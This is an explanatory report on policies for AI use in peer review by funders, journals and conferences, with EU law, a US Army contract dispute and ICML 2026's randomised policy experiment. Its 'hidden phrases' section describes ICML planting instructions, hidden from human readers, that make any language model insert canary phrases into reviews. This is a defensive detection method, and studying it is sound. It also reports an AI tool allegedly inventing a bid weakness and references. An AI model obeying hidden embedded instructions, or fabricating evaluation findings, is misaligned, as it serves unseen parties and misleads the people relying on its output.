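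The ERC forbids reviewers to have AI summarise a proposal so that they can skip reading it, even if the model runs on their own computer and discloses nothing. They may not have AI write a first draft for them to edit, or ask it whether their review has missed anything important. They may use AI to look up background information and polish their language. The ERC prefers to receive bullet points, but reviewers may have a secure tool turn theirs into paragraphs as long as it adds no new judgements.

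The ERC's ban on asking AI what a review has missed may make some reviews less informative. In ICLR's randomised trial, assessors usually found reviews more informative after reviewers had revised them in response to AI feedback. The ERC's reason is that deciding what matters is part of the reviewer's judgement, and a reviewer who has seen a model's list of omissions would probably find it hard to ignore.

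The American rule is older and is based on confidentiality. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bans reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. Reviewers must sign an agreement to comply, and those who need such technology for accessibility can ask for an exception. NIH repeated the ban in *Apply Responsibly* (July 2025). It argues that nobody can be sure where an AI tool sends or stores the data. That is a good reason to keep proposals out of public chatbots, but it doesn't apply to a model running on a reviewer's own machine. A funder that objects to AI doing the judging also needs a rule against delegating judgement to it.

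UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* is similarly strict. Assessors may use generative AI only to refine the language of a review, and they may not enter any part of the application into it. They also may not speculate about whether the applicant used AI. UKRI can bar people from applying or reviewing, even permanently, if their use of AI amounts to research misconduct.

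The German Research Foundation (DFG), by contrast, has loosened its rules. It took a restrictive position in 2023 but has allowed AI in a supporting role since 16 April 2026, according to its *Artificial Intelligence in the Review Process* (2026). Under DFG's *Guideline on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Review Process* (2026), reviewers may enter proposal text into a model if it runs on their own device, if a trustworthy institution hosts it, or if a contract stops the provider from keeping or using the text. They must disclose what they used AI for, unless they used it only to translate or to correct grammar and style. DFG's *Obligations in the Event of the Use of AI Systems* (2026) gives members of its decision-making bodies the same limited permission.

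| A reviewer wants to | ERC | DFG | UKRI | NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a proposal into a secure AI system | Yes, but not to evaluate it or avoid reading it | Yes, for support | No | No |
| Polish the language of a review | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Turn their own notes into full text | Yes, with a secure tool | Yes | Language refinement only | No |
| Have AI draft the review | No, even if they revise it | Not without their own expert assessment | No | No |

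The ERC and DFG rules differ most on AI-generated drafts of reviews. The DFG forbids reviewers to have substantial parts of a review generated "without independent expert assessment", which seems to allow a draft that the reviewer then assesses carefully. The ERC forbids such drafts because they already contain judgements. Research on automation bias supports the ERC's rule, since people who see a machine's verdict first tend to move towards it. The DFG itself warns reviewers about automation bias, and about models' bias towards established approaches over new ones.

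### Journals and other review sites

Journals mostly follow the same pattern as funders. Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, gives an overview of their rules in *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* (2025). Authors may generally use generative AI to prepare a paper, with some conditions, but many journals forbid editors and reviewers from uploading submissions to AI tools. *Science* bars reviewers from using generative AI at all, while PLOS and Wiley let them use it to translate or edit their own comments.

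The conference ICLR relies on disclosure instead. For 2026, it required authors and reviewers to declare any use of language models and held them responsible for the output. It desk-rejects papers that use AI extensively without declaring it, and announced penalties for reviewers too.

Requiring disclosure informs organisers about AI use but doesn't limit it. Sansing reports that some reviews on PREreview seem to be AI-written although the reviewer declared nothing. Other reviewers declare their AI use but publish several reviews in very quick succession. A disclosure rule can't identify the reviewers who hide their AI use, and those who publish quickly are already complying with it. PREreview has responded by expecting people to write all reviews, and by making AI use clear without being punitive.

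### What organisers may automate

Journals that restrict reviewers' use of AI are also developing AI tools for their own staff. Hoch admits that this can look hypocritical, but argues that a journal can run its tools in a controlled environment that keeps manuscripts out of training data. This addresses the confidentiality objection, but Hoch also lists a loss of rigour as a risk, and that risk is the same whoever runs the tool.

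In June 2026, seven British organisations, including UKRI, the Royal Society and Cancer Research UK, added a passage about their own use of AI to Wellcome's *Funders joint statement*. They may process applications with protected AI tools, but they do not use generative AI "to make funding decisions", and final decisions are "underpinned by human oversight".

Under this wording, a funder could argue that removing a proposal before review is "processing", not a funding decision. The statement also covers only generative AI, which it defines as AI that creates new content, so it wouldn't apply to a classifier like the one at "la Caixa". Three months after UKRI joined in this revision, CRANE's AI tool rejected half the proposals in a UKRI-funded call, as Times Higher Education reported.

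SBRI Healthcare, a British programme that funds health innovation, has a much clearer rule. In *Acceptable use of AI in an SBRI Application Process* (2026), it promises that only assessors and a panel make shortlisting and funding decisions, "with no AI involvement in the outcome determination". The promise covers shortlisting, so it rules out using AI to screen applications as well as to judge them.

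Many funders seem to hold this position but have not published it as plainly. DORA, an initiative to improve how institutions assess research, brought together more than 40 representatives of funders in March 2026. Most of the funders prohibited AI in scientific triage, but several used it for administrative work such as matching applications to assessors. UKRI lists the "centrality of human judgment" among its principles and is limiting its first trial of AI assessment to past applications.

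Literary prizes have focused their AI rules on entrants. The Caine Prize's new policy, for example, covers how writers may use AI and when the prize may run a story through an AI detector.

### What EU law requires

In the EU, data protection law limits what an organiser can automate, regardless of its own rules. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Explicit consent is one exception, but an organiser that relies on it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

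A poetry prize worth €100 probably doesn't count as significant, but a grant that pays a researcher's salary for three years very probably does, since the GDPR's examples of automated decisions include refusing online credit and screening job applicants.

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues designed the human check at "la Caixa" with Article 22 in mind. They believe that only proposals flagged for removal need this check, and that the checkers must be completely free to overrule the models.

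Having a person sign each rejection may not satisfy EU data protection law. Guidance from European data protection authorities requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, if a panel rejects almost every proposal below a certain AI mark, the marking could be the automated decision, even if a person formally approves the list.

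CRANE's applicants were in Britain, which has its own version of the GDPR. Parliament passed a law in 2025 that permits fully automated decisions in more cases, but people must still be able to contest them and get a person involved.

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it lists by purpose. The list includes systems used to admit students, select job applicants or decide who is eligible for essential public benefits. It doesn't cover research grants or literary prizes, so most AI screening of proposals and stories probably falls outside it. Fellowships that come with a job or a doctoral place are less clear, because the system would be helping to choose an employee or a student.

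For high-risk systems, the Act requires that the people in charge be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. A funder whose fellowships might fall under the Act needs to check which date applies. "la Caixa" used the Act's override provision as a guide for its own screen, and any organiser can do the same, whether or not the Act applies to them.

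### The TRAX lawsuit

A lawsuit over a US Army contract shows what can happen when an organiser can't tell which judgements came from AI. The contract, worth about $450 million, is for support services at the White Sands Missile Range. The losing bidder, Trax International, first complained to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews disputed contract awards. The GAO denied the complaint in May 2026, according to its *TRAX International Corporation (W51EW7-25-R-A003)* (2026), and Trax sued in late July.

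According to Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (2026), Trax alleges that the Army marked down its bid for a weakness that an AI tool had made up. Trax also alleges that the tool invented references to the bid and that nobody on the evaluation board checked. It says the Army has conceded that its documents don't support the criticism. The winning bid cost $29.4 million more, so Trax argues that removing the false weakness could have changed the result. Trax also says the Army's records don't show whether a person or the AI tool identified the winner's strengths. The Army declined to comment, and no ruling has been reported yet.

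In January 2026, the GAO dismissed an earlier allegation by the company Salient CRGT that a defence agency had used AI instead of its own evaluators. The law firm Burr & Forman believes the company abandoned the argument because it lacked the information to prove it. The firm's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* (2026) quotes a government call for bids which states that "Any generated report data is not saved", so a losing bidder could not find out what the AI tool had reported.

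American procurement rules specify who may make a contract decision, but not how much AI they may use, according to a news report republished by the law firm Tully Rinckey. Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026) adds that an industry lawyer expects more complaints about AI use in contract awards. Bidders may struggle to support these complaints unless agencies officially classify such uses of AI as "high-impact".

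Unlike bidders for government contracts, entrants to most prizes have no official procedure for challenging the result. An organiser that uses AI should therefore keep the model's output for each entry and a record of what people changed. Without these, the organiser can't investigate a complaint even if it wants to.

### The ICML 2026 experiment

ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. In 2026, it tested whether rules on AI change what reviewers do. According to its *LLM Policy*, the conference wanted to accommodate reviewers who already worked with AI while respecting authors who didn't want their papers fed to it.

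ICML therefore had two rules. One banned AI, with exceptions only for tools such as spelling checkers and web search. The other let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to assess the paper, suggest questions for the authors or draft the review.

For 29.4% of the 23,918 main-track papers, authors insisted on the ban. Of the reviewers ICML asked, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the policy allowing AI, and 49.9% would accept either. ICML did not apply the ban to anyone who had asked for the policy allowing AI.

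Kim and colleagues then ran two randomised comparisons. In the first, they switched some papers to the ban, which barely changed acceptance rates or marks but made reviews slightly shorter.

| | Papers under the ban | Papers under the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average mark (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
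| Average length of a review | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |

Area chairs rated reviews slightly higher when reviewers were allowed to use AI, by 0.08 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. About half of this difference disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for review length, so area chairs may simply have been rewarding length.

The other comparison randomised reviewers instead of papers. Among reviewers willing to accept either rule, 1,008 were assigned the rule banning AI and 912 the rule permitting it, and 940 papers had at least one review from each group. On those papers, the two groups' marks differed by 0.002 points on average. Reviews written under the permissive rule were 199 characters longer, but area chairs did not rate them higher.

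Kim and colleagues argue that the rules did change behaviour, so non-compliance alone can't explain why the outcomes were so similar. The detector Pangram classed 48.2% of sampled reviews as human-written among reviewers assigned to the ban on AI, and 35.4% among those assigned to the rule permitting AI. Because the gap is only 13 percentage points, the comparison of reviewers could easily have missed an effect of AI use on marks, as could the comparison of papers. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of rule made little difference at ICML, but not that AI use makes little difference to a review.

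### How many reviewers broke the rules

After the conference, 1,486 reviewers and chairs answered an anonymous survey. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5% said they had used a language model. Of those allowed some uses, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use. About a quarter had asked a model for ideas for feedback or questions, 16.2% had used one to draft an outline or part of the review, and 14.8% to identify strengths or weaknesses.

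The true figures are probably higher, because people may hide misconduct even in an anonymous survey and ICML had excluded the reviewers it caught breaking the ban. Reviewers with a top award for quality were also overrepresented, although correcting for this barely changed the results.

The ban still seems to have deterred many people. Among reviewers allowed to use a model, 91.5% did, about four times the share under the ban. Reviewers could state a preference, which explains part of this gap, but 61.7% of non-users who explained their choice mentioned the rules.

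Some reviewers went beyond what the rule allowed because they didn't know where the limit was. About four in ten used a model to check whether a paper was technically correct, which the rule neither allowed nor prohibited. One reviewer admitted to being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". This can happen when a reviewer asks a model to explain a proof, which is allowed, and learns from the answer that the proof has a gap.

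ICML had detailed rules on AI for reviewers but gave no specific guidance to area chairs, who are closer to the decision because they recommend whether to accept each paper. Of the area chairs who answered the survey, 46.9% had used a model for this work, often to combine the points made in different reviews.

### The hidden phrases

ICML caught some offenders by hiding instructions in the papers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, a blog post by the organisers (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), describes the method. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They then added instructions, hidden from human readers, for any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the file to a model and pasted its answer into the review form, the phrases appeared in the submitted review.

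An honest reviewer is extremely unlikely to use both phrases by chance. If a review contains seven phrases from the dictionary, the chance that they include both of the paper's phrases is about (7/170,000)², or 1 in 590 million. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban, the chance of any false match is therefore about 1 in 11,000. The organisers estimated it at 1 in 10,000. A person also checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was quoting it.

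The check identified 795 reviews that broke the ban, written by 506 people. ICML deleted the reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had broken the ban in more than half of their reviews. It also desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the author who had to review in return for submitting the paper had broken the ban. This penalty affected co-authors who may have known nothing about the violation. Some area chairs had to find new reviewers, and some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews.

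The method produces very few false accusations but misses most offenders. The 506 reviewers were fewer than 5% of those under the ban, while 22.5% of survey respondents admitted using a model. In the organisers' tests, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time, so failures to follow them explain only part of the gap. A reviewer could also avoid detection by rewording the model's answer, or by asking about the paper without copying any text. The method was publicly known for almost the whole review period, and several survey respondents called it "already obsolete".

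The phrases are also much less useful for enforcing the limits of the permission. The same check flagged about 2.9% of the 34,000 reviews written under it, but ICML took no action. Those reviewers were allowed to upload the paper and have a model polish their text, so finding the phrases didn't prove that they had asked the model to judge the paper.

### Why detectors can't settle it

AI detectors analyse the finished text, so they don't depend on hidden instructions. But they can't distinguish reviews written by a model from reviews where a model only improved the English. Saha and colleagues, as summarised by Kim and colleagues, tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews. The detectors often labelled human-written reviews as machine-written when a model had only polished them. Those reviewers may have followed the rules of the ERC, the DFG, UKRI, PLOS and Wiley.

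A detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 530 of 53,000 honest reviews, and ICML might have rejected hundreds of papers as a result.

The results from the AI detector Pangram at ICML are hard to interpret. On papers under the ban, Pangram classed only 52.2% of sampled reviews as human-written, yet 77.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had not used a model. Some reviewers may have lied, and honest ones may have been more likely to answer the survey. The detector may also have reacted to grammar checkers, which the ban allowed. ICML was right not to treat such results as proof. If it had, it would have suspected about half of the reviews written under the ban, instead of 795.

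Detectors can still measure trends or help an organiser choose which reviews to check more closely. The Australian Research Council's policy on AI took effect in April 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Generative AI policy updated by Australian Research Council*, the council asks assessors about their use of AI and may remove an assessment if it suspects inappropriate use, but it imposes further consequences only after an investigation. That seems fair, because removing one assessment does much less harm than a false finding of misconduct.

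### Which rules an organiser can verify

Most funders don't claim to check whether reviewers comply. The DFG (2026) told reviewers that it trusts them to follow its AI rules, though it may treat a breach as scientific misconduct. The funders at DORA's meetings took the same approach. They also noted that disclosure is becoming harder to define, because ordinary office software now includes AI.

| Rule | How to check it | What the check misses |
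|---|---|---|
| Do not upload the entry to an AI system | Hidden phrases in each file | Private notes, reworded answers, models that ignore the phrases |
| Do not use an AI summary in place of reading | Ask the reviewer about details of the entry | Reviewers who asked the model for those details |
| Use AI only to polish language | Compare the reviewer's notes with the final review | Notes written by AI |
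| Disclose any use of AI | Ask, and investigate contradictions | Anyone who lies consistently |
| Include no invented facts or references | Look them up | Very little |
| Let no machine reject an entry alone | Records of who opened each entry, when and for how long | Readers who open an entry without reading it |

The ERC's non-delegation rule is among the hardest to enforce, because nobody can see what reviewers do on their own computers and a good AI summary may leave no trace in the review. The rule may still be worth having, since the ICML survey suggests that many reviewers obey a ban because it exists. But a funder can honestly tell applicants only that it told reviewers not to rely on AI, not that every reviewer complied.

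Some survey respondents at ICML suggested that conferences give every reviewer access to an approved model and record how they use it. Organisers could then see whether a reviewer had asked the model to explain an equation or to judge the paper. This would help reviewers who want to follow the rules, and it would settle the confidentiality problem. Reviewers could still break the rules by using a different model.

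It is easier to hold reviewers responsible for what their reviews contain. ICML threatened disciplinary action for invented content under both of its rules. An area chair can find out in a few minutes that a cited paper doesn't exist, without having to know whether the reviewer or a chatbot made it up. Such a check won't reveal that a review is shallow if every statement in it is true, but an area chair who reads the paper can judge that too.

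Rules for organisers are the easiest to verify, because the organiser controls the submission system and can record all activity in it. SBRI Healthcare could let an outside auditor confirm that people had opened and marked every application before shortlisting. A funder that uses an AI screen could show an auditor each flag, the time a person spent on it and the reasons for the final decision. The joint statement by British funders requires no such records, so applicants have to take "underpinned by human oversight" on trust.
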